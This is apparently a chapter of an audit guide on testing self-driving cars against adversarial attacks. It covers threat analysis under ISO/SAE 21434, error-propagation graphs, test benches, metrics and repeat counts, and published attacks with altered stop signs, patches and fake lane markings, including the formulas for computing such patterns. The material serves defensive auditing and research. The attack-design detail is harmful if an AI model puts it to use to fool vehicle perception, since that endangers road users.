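ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, includes a method for setting the scope of an audit, called threat analysis and risk assessment. Manufacturers also use it to support official approvals. An auditor could apply the method to the altered stop sign, for example.

The team begins by listing assets, meaning anything whose confidentiality, integrity or availability matters. Here the asset is the car's information about who has the right of way, and its integrity matters. Gupta and Passerone group the points where a vision system can be attacked into data, model and input. These categories are useful for checking the list of assets, because teams that think mainly about sensors can forget the training recordings and the trained model.

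A damage scenario describes the harm that follows if the asset is compromised. In this example, the taxi enters the junction and hits a crossing car. A threat scenario adds the cause, in this case that somebody has altered the sign so that the taxi misreads it. An attack path sets out the actions the attacker has to take. Here, the attacker obtains a similar detector, calculates a pattern and puts it on the sign. The attacker also needs a taxi to arrive while other traffic is crossing.

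The team rates the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. One method in the standard considers the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment the attack requires. The rating therefore depends on the assumptions in the threat model. If several paths lead to the same harm, the easiest one normally determines the rating, so a team that overlooks a path can badly underrate a threat.

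The standard also includes a simpler rating based only on access, which ranks network attacks as the most feasible and attacks that need physical access as the least feasible. This rating is reasonable for computer intrusions but works poorly for altered signs, because the attacker has to be on the street but never has to touch the car.

The team rates impact in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each from negligible to severe. "Severe" is the highest safety rating and covers life-threatening and fatal injuries, so one death and a hundred deaths get the same rating. An auditor concerned about fleet-wide attacks should record the number of cars affected separately.

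Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the standard lets each organization choose how to combine them. The team then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain each risk. For example, it can avoid a risk by keeping the taxi out of temporary roadworks, or reduce it by checking signs against the map. It can also share the risk with a supplier or insurer, or retain it and record the reason. Auditors should read those reasons closely, because a team can easily justify doing nothing by underrating the feasibility of an attack.

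The following table illustrates risk ratings with invented values for an imaginary robotaxi. Impact scores are 1 (moderate), 2 (major) or 3 (severe), and feasibility scores run from 0 (very low) to 3 (high). The risk value is the sum of the two scores minus one, with a minimum of 1.

| Threat (illustration only) | Impact | Feasibility at first | Risk at first | Feasibility corrected | Risk corrected |
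|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign sends the taxi across a junction | Severe | Medium | 4 | Very low | 2 |
| Objects at the roadside strand the taxi | Moderate | High | 3 | High | 3 |
| Thief copies cabin recordings from a server | Major | Low | 2 | Low | 2 |
| False car in the lidar data causes hard braking | Major | Very low | 1 | Medium | 3 |

For the altered stop sign, the team at first considered only how cheap stickers are. It forgot that this taxi's map contains every permanent stop sign, so the attacker would also have to falsify the taxi's position. For the lidar attack, it considered only a false car directly in front of the taxi and missed an easier route through prediction. Correcting both mistakes moves the false car from last place to joint first and the altered sign from first to joint last, although no impact rating has changed. If the team could test only two threats,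 it would have chosen one of them wrongly using the first ranking. Temporary signs would need a separate row because the map does not contain them.

### Following an error through the car

The standard requires attack paths but offers little help in judging whether a false sensor reading will affect braking. Zhang and colleagues designed the System Error Propagation Graph for this purpose, drawing on the 121 papers in their survey. The nodes in this diagram represent physical attacks, errors inside the system, and consequences on the road such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before the error can pass on. Some arrows start from several nodes, for example where the car loses an object only if both the camera and the lidar miss it.

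Each node has a few attributes. Precision is how much control the attacker has over the error. Continuity is low if the error affects a single frame, medium if it affects several frames but not reliably, and high if it appears in every frame. Intensity is how much the error differs from ordinary faults, and is low if nobody could tell the two apart. Distance is how far from the car the effect appears. Two yes-or-no attributes record whether the victim's car is moving and whether the false reading changes over time.

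An error normally keeps its attributes as it passes from one stage to the next, but a set of rules can change or stop it:

- An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets medium continuity at most.
- Sensor fusion passes the error on only if the attacked sensor outweighs the others.
- Tracking accepts an error of medium continuity and can raise it to high.
- Prediction requires high continuity, and both tracking and prediction require a false reading that changes over time.
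- Hard braking or a collision requires a close effect on a moving car.

These ratings involve judgment. Eykholt and colleagues' altered stop sign fooled their network in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car, which would mean medium continuity under the 90% rule, but Zhang and colleagues assign high continuity to sign attacks as a group. To limit such inconsistencies, they had two experts draw each graph independently and then settle their differences.

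### The false car in the lidar data

Zhang and colleagues use the false lidar car, which an attacker creates with laser pulses, as their worked example. On the direct route, the detector reports the false car, fusion accepts it, and the planner brakes hard. This works only if the false car appears close to the self-driving car. The attack is weakest at that range because a real object a few meters away reflects a dense pattern of points, while the attacker can inject only a limited number within a narrow angle. Newer lidars also have protections against false pulses.

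The route through tracking and prediction can start farther away, with a moving false car that the tracker follows from frame to frame. Suppose the false car appears beside the curb 30 meters ahead and starts to pull out sideways at 1.5 meters per second, with three meters to cover before it is in the taxi's lane. A simple prediction puts it there in two seconds, just when a taxi travelling at 15 meters per second would reach the same spot. The predicted collision can make the planner brake while the false car is still 30 meters away.

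This route requires a steady object rather than a close one. Zhang and colleagues think existing methods can achieve that, but they argue from published results and did not test it on a car. Two of them had earlier found that prediction errors were much harder to sustain over six frames than to produce in one. Sensor fusion may also reject the false car, but researchers have rarely checked this. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localization in the survey were tested against a system that uses it.

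Whether an attack works also depends on the details of the software. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the paths of objects before predicting their motion and may not make predictions for slow objects. An auditor can turn the graph into a series of checks on whether the false car lasts long enough, whether fusion accepts it, whether the predictor extends its motion, and whether the planner then brakes hard. If the answer to any of these is reliably no, the attack can't succeed by that route, but the auditor can't rule out the threat until the other routes have been checked too.

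### How far to trust the graphs

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 vehicle security specialists to each review the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, but only 53% approved of its treatment of uncertainty. About three quarters thought an expert could draw such a graph for a familiar paper in under an hour. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because approving a finished graph is easier than drawing the same one independently, and nobody compared the graphs with the behavior of real cars.

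The researchers also tested whether language models could draw the graphs. They gave OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instructions and the full text of a paper, but no example graph. They later repeated the work across the surveyed papers with GPT-5 Thinking. Every graph contained a complete chain from attack to consequence, and 65–70% had no structural errors. Most of the rest had one or two, such as an invented node or a link the paper did not support. The models rarely found mistakes in the human graphs.

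These results come from 2025 models, and the researchers judged the output themselves. The task was also easier than an auditor's, since the models summarized attacks that somebody had already described. A language model could produce a useful first draft, but an engineer who knows the car would have to check every arrow.

The graphs seem most useful for finding routes that nobody has tried. The researchers used them to propose twelve new attacks and tried three on recorded driving data. In one, they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the car's predicted path disappeared. No vehicle was reacting to the data, so the experiment shows that the route is promising but not that it would cause a crash.

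A more serious limit for current robotaxis is that the method assumes separate stages for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues excluded end-to-end designs. On a car with a single driving network, an auditor may be unable to check many of the graph's intermediate conditions.

### What researchers have attacked so far

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues asked, more narrowly, which attacks on deep learning models have changed how a whole vehicle behaves. They reduced 9,748 search results from January 2017 to January 2024 to 21 papers, excluding attacks that only blinded a sensor and experiments that reported a model's mistakes but not the vehicle's behavior.

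Thirteen of the 21 papers present attacks on perception, seven on end-to-end models and one on planning. None presents attacks on localization or control. This gap reflects how the papers were selected as much as the state of research, because Zhang and colleagues list several localization attacks, including some that use false satellite signals to send a car off the road. An auditor who took the gap as evidence of safety would leave out a well-documented threat.

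The papers also cover attackers' goals unevenly. Most report crashes, lane departures or sudden changes of speed. Three report a vehicle running a stop sign or traffic light, and only one reports a collision with a pedestrian. Theft of private data is absent because the taxonomy covers only failures in a vehicle's behavior.

Most of the attacks in the taxonomy relied on full knowledge of the model but little or no knowledge of the surrounding system, so keeping the system's design secret would have stopped few of them. Protecting the model could be more useful, especially for cars with several kinds of sensor, where almost every attack depended on knowing the model.

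### Common scoping mistakes

The most basic mistake is not stating the threat model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues often had to infer the attacker's knowledge and access from a paper's description of its algorithm, and at first they disagreed more about the attacker's knowledge than about any other category. Auditors make this mistake when they report that "the attack worked in 70% of trials" without mentioning whether the testers had the model file.

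Another mistake is to define the goal as harm on the road but measure something else, as when a paper discusses collisions in its introduction but counts misread images in its results. A related problem is choosing a single convenient scene. Researchers usually demonstrate sign attacks on stop signs and have studied errors on other signs less, so a general claim about "traffic signs" is suspect if it rests on one stop sign at one junction.

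Testers sometimes switch off protections to make an attack easier to run. This can be a sensible way to study one component, but the conclusion then applies to a configuration that isn't used on the road. Often the setup description mentions the restriction, in phrases such as "camera only" or "without map data", while the summary refers to the whole vehicle. Tests can also leave out supplier components. If a report excludes the map, the pretrained model or the remote support center, it cannot support a conclusion about the complete service.

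Auditors may rate a threat "infeasible" because one attack failed, and describe only that attack in their report, as the team in the illustration did with the false car. Readers should check which alternatives the auditors considered and why they rejected each one, and compare the number of days the testers worked with the time assumed for the attacker.

Scope can also go out of date. Dede and colleagues recommended assessing AI components throughout their life rather than once during development, because updates and new data can change how they behave. If a report gives no software version, map version or operating area, readers cannot tell whether the tested car is the one now on the road.

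## Choosing the test bench and the measure of success

Once auditors have a threat model, they must decide where to run the attacks and what counts as a success. Most published attack results come from component-level tests, which measure the error of one part in isolation, such as an object detector. A system-level test measures what the whole vehicle does as its actions change what it senses next. An attack that causes large errors in a component-level test can turn out to be harmless in a system-level test.

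### Why a fooled detector need not mean a dangerous car

Suppose an attack hides an obstacle until the car is 20 meters away. If the car travels at speed *v*, needs time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *a*, its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay needs 16 meters to stop from 25 mph, covering 5.6 meters before it brakes and 10.4 meters while braking. If a detector error leaves it 20 meters from the obstacle, it stops with 4 meters to spare. At 65 mph, the same error causes a crash at about 62 mph, because the car needs 85 meters to stop.

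The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Shen and colleagues tested software that planned to slow down at 3.4 m/s². At that rate the car needs 24 meters to stop from 25 mph and would reach the obstacle at about 12 mph. An auditor has to ask the developer whether the car brakes harder in an emergency, and should repeat the calculation for a wet road.

An attack can also fail because it starts too late. Once a tracker has registered an object, it keeps the object for a while even if the detector stops reporting it, and some commercial cars also keep signs in memory. In the software that Shen and colleagues tested, the tracker registered a stop sign after four frames and dropped it only after 40 missed frames in a row, or two seconds. If a detector missed 90% of frames independently, it would have a $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, chance of missing all of a given 40 frames. At 98%, the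 chance would still be only 45%. These figures are rough because real misses tend to come in clusters. But they help explain an earlier estimate, cited by Shen and colleagues, that an attack on the detector alone could succeed up to 98% of the time and still not affect tracking.

### How often researchers tested the whole car

Shen and colleagues found that few researchers had checked for such effects. In their survey, which ended in 2021, 25.4% of the work included a system-level test. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. In comparable surveys, 100% of attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition tested the whole system. Cost probably explains much of the difference, since a self-driving research car cost about $250,000 and needed a test site and safety precautions.

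To find out how much the omission mattered, the researchers reproduced three attacks that hide stop signs, including the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. They ran the attacks in a simulator against software with a detector, tracker, planner and controller. They planned 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, and averaged ten runs for each setting.

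Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third, ShapeShifter, did so only at 10 mph, although judging by the detector alone, it should have worked better at higher speeds. In sunny conditions at noon, the detector missed the sign in about 91% of frames within the last 10 meters at 10 mph, and in nearly 100% at the higher speeds, where the car stopped every time. The attack worked at 10 mph because it had more time. At a steady 10 mph, a car takes about 45 frames to cover those 10 meters, enough for the tracker to drop the sign, but at 15 mph it takes only about 30. When the software could also use a stop sign stored in its map, the car stopped even at 10 mph.

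This experiment is narrower than one might expect from the number 45. The detailed results cover changes in light and weather only at 25 mph and only for two of the attacks. The researchers could not reproduce the third attack, so they made the detector fail at the rates reported in the attack's original paper.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used real images to address part of this problem. They printed full-size altered signs, put them beside a road and filmed them from 45 meters down to 4. They calculated how often each detector found the sign at each distance and applied those rates in a simulator at 25, 30 and 35 mph. None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation, although the average success rates against the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed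 about 15 meters to brake, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters away.

In the second half of the study, however, Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign looks at each distance and how the car brakes. The violation rate rose by around 70%, presumably meaning percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations. A car can resist every published attack because the attackers optimized for the wrong thing, so an audit should include at least one attack designed against the complete vehicle.

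The two studies are not independent. Four of the five researchers on the second also worked on the first, and both studies used the same simulator. The second study's method may also underestimate the attacks. If the detector missed 60% of frames at some distance, the simulation dropped 60% of detections at random, which breaks up the long runs of misses that defeat a tracker. Replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would be a fairer test.

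Later surveys describe much the same gap. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticize the field for lacking common evaluation criteria and say researchers often don't adequately investigate the effects on vehicle control. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, whose search left only 21 papers, count an attack as a system-level failure only if the vehicle's behavior departs from its functional or safety requirements, so someone has to write those requirements down before the test. Zhang and colleagues use graphs to trace errors through a car on paper, and recommend using them alongside realistic experiments, not in place of them.

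### Three driving agents in one simulator

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving agents that they had not built or modified. A driving agent is all the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. The three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which teams submit agents to drive set routes in the open-source simulator CARLA. All three use only cameras to view the road. TCP and NEAT plan a series of points for the car to follow, while Rails outputs driving commands directly.

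The attacker in this study knows everything about the agent's neural network but nothing about the rest of its software, and can put printed patches in a public place. The researchers chose a straight road and a right turn in the same simulated town. Without a patch, all three agents drove through both with no infractions. To create the patches, the researchers drove each agent through the location several times, recorded its camera images and searched for patterns that would push the network toward the wrong output.

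The first goal was to make the car stop on the straight road. This worked against all three agents. With TCP, the researchers compared four conditions: no patch, a patch of random noise, a patch calculated without correcting for the simulator's lighting, and a patch calculated with that correction. Only the last one stopped the car, and it did so in all three trials.

The second goal was to steer the car into the opposite lane on the straight road, or to make it miss the turn. At first every patch failed, even though the patches misled the networks. On the straight road, TCP's network aimed left, but the car kept to its lane. Both TCP and NEAT have a rule that compares the planned direction with the next point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent uses its satellite position to steer toward the route point. Each agent also has a controller that converts the planned path into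 steering commands and can dampen the effect of an unusual path.

The researchers then switched off the rules to see which part had protected the car. Without its rule, TCP followed the patch out of its lane, but NEAT still made the turn, probably because of its controller. To separate the effects of the rules and the controller, the researchers replaced the network's output with a fixed wrong direction, a much cruder error than any patch had caused. The cars stayed in their lanes until the rules were switched off, when NEAT's controller let the fixed direction through and the car committed a lane infraction. The controller had therefore resisted only the weaker error caused by the patch.

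The study reports no steering results for Rails, which is unfortunate because Rails might have been the easiest of the three to steer off course. It does not use route points from the satellite receiver, so it cannot apply this kind of rule. TCP's protection also has gaps. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town, but this does not show what would happen in the rest. An attacker who could falsify the car's position might even use the rule against the car.

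The experiment is good evidence that the software around a neural network can determine whether an attack succeeds, but poor evidence of how often attacks would succeed on real roads. It covers only three agents from 2021 and 2022 in two locations, and as far as the researchers know, no deployed vehicle uses these agents. The researchers made the attack easier by using full access to the networks and by turning off lighting effects on the patches, so that sunlight and shadow did not change the printed colors. But they did not design a steering attack to get past the rules, as a determined attacker would try to do. *AD$^2$* (2026) similarly criticizes other research on end-to-end driving for unrealistic white-box access and a lack of tests on current agents that combine several sensors.

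### Where to run the tests

Shen and colleagues rate real vehicles best for realism and simulation best for cost, safety and repeatability. The table extends their comparison to five kinds of test bench. The ratings for the other benches are judgments and will vary with the equipment.

| Test bench | Realism | Cost | Safety | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Complete driving behavior, artificial sensor data | Low | No physical risk | High, but rarely perfect |
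| Hardware in the loop | The car's own computer and timing, mostly artificial sensor data | Medium | Little physical risk | High |
| Small robot cars | Real camera and movement, low speed, simple software | Low | Little physical risk | Medium |
| Test track | Real car, sensors and attack, little traffic | High | Manageable with trained staff | Medium, because light and weather change |
| Public road | Real traffic and surroundings | High | Unacceptable for live attacks | Low |

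Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of trials, and auditors can use it to search for the speeds and distances at which an attack is most dangerous. Its main weakness is that it tests the detector on computer-generated images. Shen and colleagues checked this by driving toward a real altered stop sign 20 times at 10 mph and comparing the detector's confidence with a similar run in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.75, which they considered sufficient for this kind of test. That judgment may be generous, because detectors usually become more confident as a sign gets closer and fills more of the image, so two approaches would show some correlation even if the simulator represented the attack badly. An auditor should compare the distances at which the detector starts or stops detecting the sign, since those determine whether the car can stop.

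In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the car's actual computer to a simulator, which can reveal delays that a fast desktop machine would hide. At 65 mph, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds almost three meters to the stopping distance. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links the simulator to a moving vehicle. The paper lists five lines of commercial cars that the platform supports, including Tesla's Model 3 and Y. It is three pages long and contains no test results, so it only describes what such a bench could do.

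Small robot cars are cheap enough for a university laboratory. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two single-camera models driving at one to two meters per second. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving as a baseline, followed by eight seconds of attack. Such trials can show how an attack affects a real camera, motor and computer, but not whether a full-size car would stop in time. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier example, a robot moving at two meters per second needs only 1.3 meters to stop.

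The researchers also used the robot's own computer to run some attacks. One of these recalculated its changes to the image many times per frame, which slowed down the steering. This delay is realistic for the attacker they assumed, who has already broken into the car, but a person who leaves a printed pattern at the roadside would not cause it.

A test on a full-size car is not necessarily a system-level test. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three path-planning models on a moving Audi Q8 at three intersections. They compared normal operation with two kinds of attack, the strongest of which shifted the end of the planned path by up to about eight meters. The plans never reached the car's controls, which kept the experiment safe but left it unknown whether the car would have left its lane or recovered a moment later.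 The attack changed the list of 97 numbers that described the scene to the models, so the study assumes that the attacker has already got past the sensors and the detector.

On a test track, auditors can let the car respond to a real altered sign, with soft targets instead of people and a driver who can take over. They should use track time for the few cases that looked most dangerous in simulation and some that looked safe, because testing only the predicted failures could miss others. Public roads are useful for recording normal driving and for tests like the one with the Audi, in which attacked outputs never control the vehicle. Auditors should not put an altered sign on an open road, since other people's cars might respond to it.

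### What to record

For an attack meant to cause a crash, testers should record every collision, including those in which another driver was at fault, along with the speed at impact and what the car hit. *Off the Rails* (2026) scores planners partly on whether they avoid causing a collision, which is a sensible way to judge driving skill. But if a false obstacle makes a taxi brake and the car behind runs into it, a test could record no failure if it attributes the collision to the second driver.

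Collisions are also rare enough that a short test may miss a serious problem. Minimum distance, the smallest gap between the car and any other object, distinguishes a car that passed a pedestrian by three meters from one that passed by 30 centimeters. Time to collision accounts for speed by dividing the gap by the rate at which it is closing, so a ten-meter gap closing at five meters per second leaves two seconds.

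For steering attacks, the auditor needs to know how far the car left its lane and for how long. For attacks meant to strand the car, the natural measure is route completion, the share of the planned route that the car finishes. Route completion can be misleading on its own, because a car that runs a red light may still complete the route. For stop signs, Shen and colleagues recorded whether the car stopped, whether it crossed the line and by how much, which distinguishes a car that stops half a meter late from one that never slows down. For tests with a human driver, Liu and colleagues propose counting takeovers, but a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one.

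Combined scores need particular care. *Off the Rails* combines collisions, time to collision, driving direction and other measures into one number, and counts an attack as successful whenever the score falls below its value without the attack. A drop from 0.90 to 0.89 therefore counts as a success, just as a drop to zero does. The researchers also calculated each patch from one recorded drive and evaluated it on scenes from the same drive, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the patch would work elsewhere. An auditor should set the threshold before testing, for example "the front wheels cross the stop line," and keep the drives used in the final test separate from those used to design the attack.

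Testers should still record what happens inside the software. Wong and colleagues logged both the direction the network chose and the steering command the car received. Without the log of the network's choices, they would have known only that the steering attacks failed, and might have concluded that the networks were robust.

### How many repeats

Simulators do not always give the same result twice. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant differences between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces such differences to physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time. The driving software can also behave differently from run to run, which was the main reason many failures of Baidu's Apollo software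 could not be fully reproduced in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021).

Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of the tests were flaky, and the researchers discarded them. Discarding them is reasonable when building a clean dataset, but a security auditor should keep them. Even if an attack works only once in 20 attempts, an attacker who can reach every taxi on a busy street will soon succeed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. In an audit, the results on which they disagree are worth checking on a test track.

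The number of repeats depends on how small a success rate the auditor wants to rule out. If an attack fails in all *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails three times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%. After ten straight failures it could be as high as 26%, and after 30, about 10%. An auditor needs 59 straight failures to bring that upper limit below 5%, and about 300 to bring it below 1%. Wang and colleagues' ten runs at each speed therefore show that the older attacks were unreliable, but not that any of them always fails. Likewise, Wong and colleagues stopped TCP in three out of three trials, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%.

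A practical plan might use ten runs per condition to find promising attacks, then at least 60 for any condition that the report will call safe. The runs should vary the starting position, speed and light within the limits of the threat model, because repeating the same run 60 times mostly measures the simulator's own variation.

### Two controls for every test

A no-attack control repeats the test with an ordinary sign or an empty road to measure how often the car fails without an attack. In data from Wang and colleagues, one attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against YOLOv2, an older detector, meaning that the detector missed the altered sign that often across nine ranges of distance. Averaging their figures for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, because this detector could not find any stop sign more than 25 meters away. The attack added only about five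 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 meters, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one.

Small tests can also produce a difference by chance. Suppose a car crosses the line in five of 20 runs with an attack and in one of 20 without it. If the attack had no effect, at least five of those six failures would still fall among the attack runs about 9% of the time. Testers should alternate the two kinds of run instead of doing all the controls first, since *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* found that the simulator became slower and less responsive over a long series of tests.

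A random-pattern control replaces the calculated pattern with a meaningless one of the same size and position, with similar colors and contrast. Any large patch covers part of a sign or looks unusual on a road, so this control shows whether the calculated pattern has an effect beyond that. In Wong and colleagues' test of TCP, the car drove over random noise without stopping, so the presence of a patch alone could not explain the result.

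If the random pattern does cause the failure, the auditor has found a different and possibly worse problem, because an attacker would not need a copy of the model or any knowledge of machine learning. Accidental marks might have the same effect, so the developer should also look for the failure in records of normal driving.

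## Testing camera perception with altered signs, objects and road markings

Researchers have attacked cameras more than any other part of self-driving systems. Their success rates range from nearly 100% against a detector in a laboratory to nearly zero against commercially available cars. Much of the difference comes from how the testers calculated the attack pattern and what the car does with a sign after detecting it.

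### How testers calculate a pattern

To apply the optimization introduced earlier to an object detector, the tester first has to define the loss. YOLO v2, a detector common in early experiments, divides each image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, which gives 1,805 possible locations for an object. The sign stays hidden only if the probability of "stop sign" is below the detection threshold in every box. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues therefore made the highest of these probabilities as small as possible:

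$$\min_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{b}\,P_b\big(t(x+d)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(d)+\mathrm{NPS}(d)$$

The symbols are the same as in the earlier formula, with *P_b* as the probability of a stop sign in box *b*. The last two terms help the pattern work in the physical world. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. The researchers added the TV term because pixelated patterns stopped working as the camera moved away. NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce. For each color in the pattern, it multiplies together that color's distances from all the printable colors, so a printable color scores zero.

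An appearing attack only has to change the detector's output for one box. The tester raises the detector's confidence that some box contains an object, and then the probability it assigns to the object being a stop sign.

Averaging over views is harder for a detector than for a classifier, because the sign can be anywhere in the image. Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed when the sign moved, probably because the detector was using different cells and parts of the network. They solved this by moving and rotating the sign at random during the search. Faster R-CNN, another common detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each one. Several regions can overlap the same sign, so *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacks the labels of all those regions together.

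Testers also use a mask to confine the pattern to the surface of the sign, or to a few sticker-shaped areas. ShapeShifter changed only the red part of a stop sign and left the white letters alone, so that people could still read the word. More visible patterns generally work better at a distance and in poor light. An audit report should therefore include a photograph of the altered sign, since a successful attack with a garish poster is weak evidence that two small stickers would also work.

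### The claim that detectors were safe

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that altered signs probably posed little threat to a moving car. They expected each pattern to work only within a narrow range of distances, so the car would read the sign correctly in most frames and could rely on the majority reading.

Researchers printed altered stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters to simulate full-size signs several meters away. With one method of attack, the YOLO object detector found 29% of the altered signs at the shorter distance, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At the longer distance the attack had almost no effect, with detection rates of 27% and 28%. They also drove toward larger printed signs with a camera on the windshield. The detector rarely missed an altered sign, though in one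 case it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames.

The experiment was sound, but the paper's title overstated its findings. None of the attack methods optimized a pattern for more than one view. The researchers acknowledged that their loss was not ideal, because it changed many detector outputs unrelated to stop signs. One of their results also contradicted the idea that distance protects the car. Signs altered to fool a separate classifier cut YOLO's detection rate at 1.5 meters from 30% to 7%, a larger effect than at 0.5 meters, probably because those patterns were coarser. This result rests on only 30 signs, but it suggests that an attacker could design patterns to work from farther away.

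The same group's October test of Eykholt and colleagues' signs seemed to support its claim. But by December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) had reported fooling both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects. The attacks needed large changes, and Chen, Cornelius and colleagues objected that even people would find the altered sign hard to see against its background.

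Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 attack was more practical. They covered a real stop sign with a printed poster or put two rectangular stickers on it, then filmed it, starting 30 feet away and stopping when the sign left the frame. They computed the patterns using YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table shows how often each detector missed the sign.

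| Share of frames without a stop sign detection | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These results refuted the general claim that physical patterns cannot fool detectors. They also show how much less effective an attack can be outdoors and against a different model. The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused all of the misses. The researchers also tried an appearing attack, putting stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames.

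ShapeShifter achieved the harder goal of making Faster R-CNN report a chosen wrong object. In photographs taken indoors from 5 to 40 feet and at angles of up to 60 degrees, the detector labelled one altered stop sign a person 87% of the time. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) added hiding and appearing attacks on YOLO v3 and measured success as a share of video frames. None of these figures measures how a whole car would behave.

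### A production car in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested the sign recognition of a commercial car whose software they could not inspect. They used classifiers they had trained themselves to generate altered speed limit signs, allowing only shades of gray so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and checked which ones fooled a different classifier. About 100 did so in more than 90% of the views where that classifier could read the unaltered sign. The researchers chose some of these by hand, printed them and drove the car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

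About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers had already discarded most of the candidates, so this rate does not represent altered signs in general. Before screening, they had expected fewer than 5% of the candidates to transfer. But a real attacker could screen patterns in the same way, so the 40% may reflect the risk better than the result of testing unselected patterns would.

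The scoring also affects the result. The researchers counted both a wrong speed limit and an unexpected fault, in which the recognition system froze for about a minute, as successful attacks. They counted no reaction as a failure. An auditor testing whether someone can hide a speed limit would count no reaction as a success, so the same drives could produce a higher success rate.

### Patterns on the road and projected images

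An attack on lane markings has to account for the car's steering, which changes what the camera sees next. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. Researchers at Tencent had already made a Tesla follow false lane lines on a surface without real ones, but Sato and colleagues wanted to mislead a car on a normally marked road. They used a patch that looks like a dirty road repair, left the real lane lines unchanged, and kept the patch's pattern darker than those lines.

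OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering angle can change, so one completely wrong camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters at 45 mph, and the car has to move 735 millimeters to leave a highway lane. The researchers therefore predicted how the car would move after each wrong frame, calculated what its camera would see from the new position, and optimized the pattern over the whole sequence. They could not directly calculate how a change in the image would affect the steering, so they used a loss function designed to bend the detected lane lines.

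In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average. The researchers compared that time with an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, because OpenPilot is a Level 2 system and relies on the driver to correct it. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. A real car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on.

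In the real-car trials, the researchers fed the recorded effects of the attack into the car's software instead of driving the car over a printed patch. The trials therefore show that the steering error is dangerous, but not that a patch on the road would cause it. The attacker also had full knowledge of OpenPilot. An attacker has more time against a driverless taxi because there is no driver to react, but the taxi usually also has a detailed map and other sensors whose data can conflict with the lane lines in the camera image.

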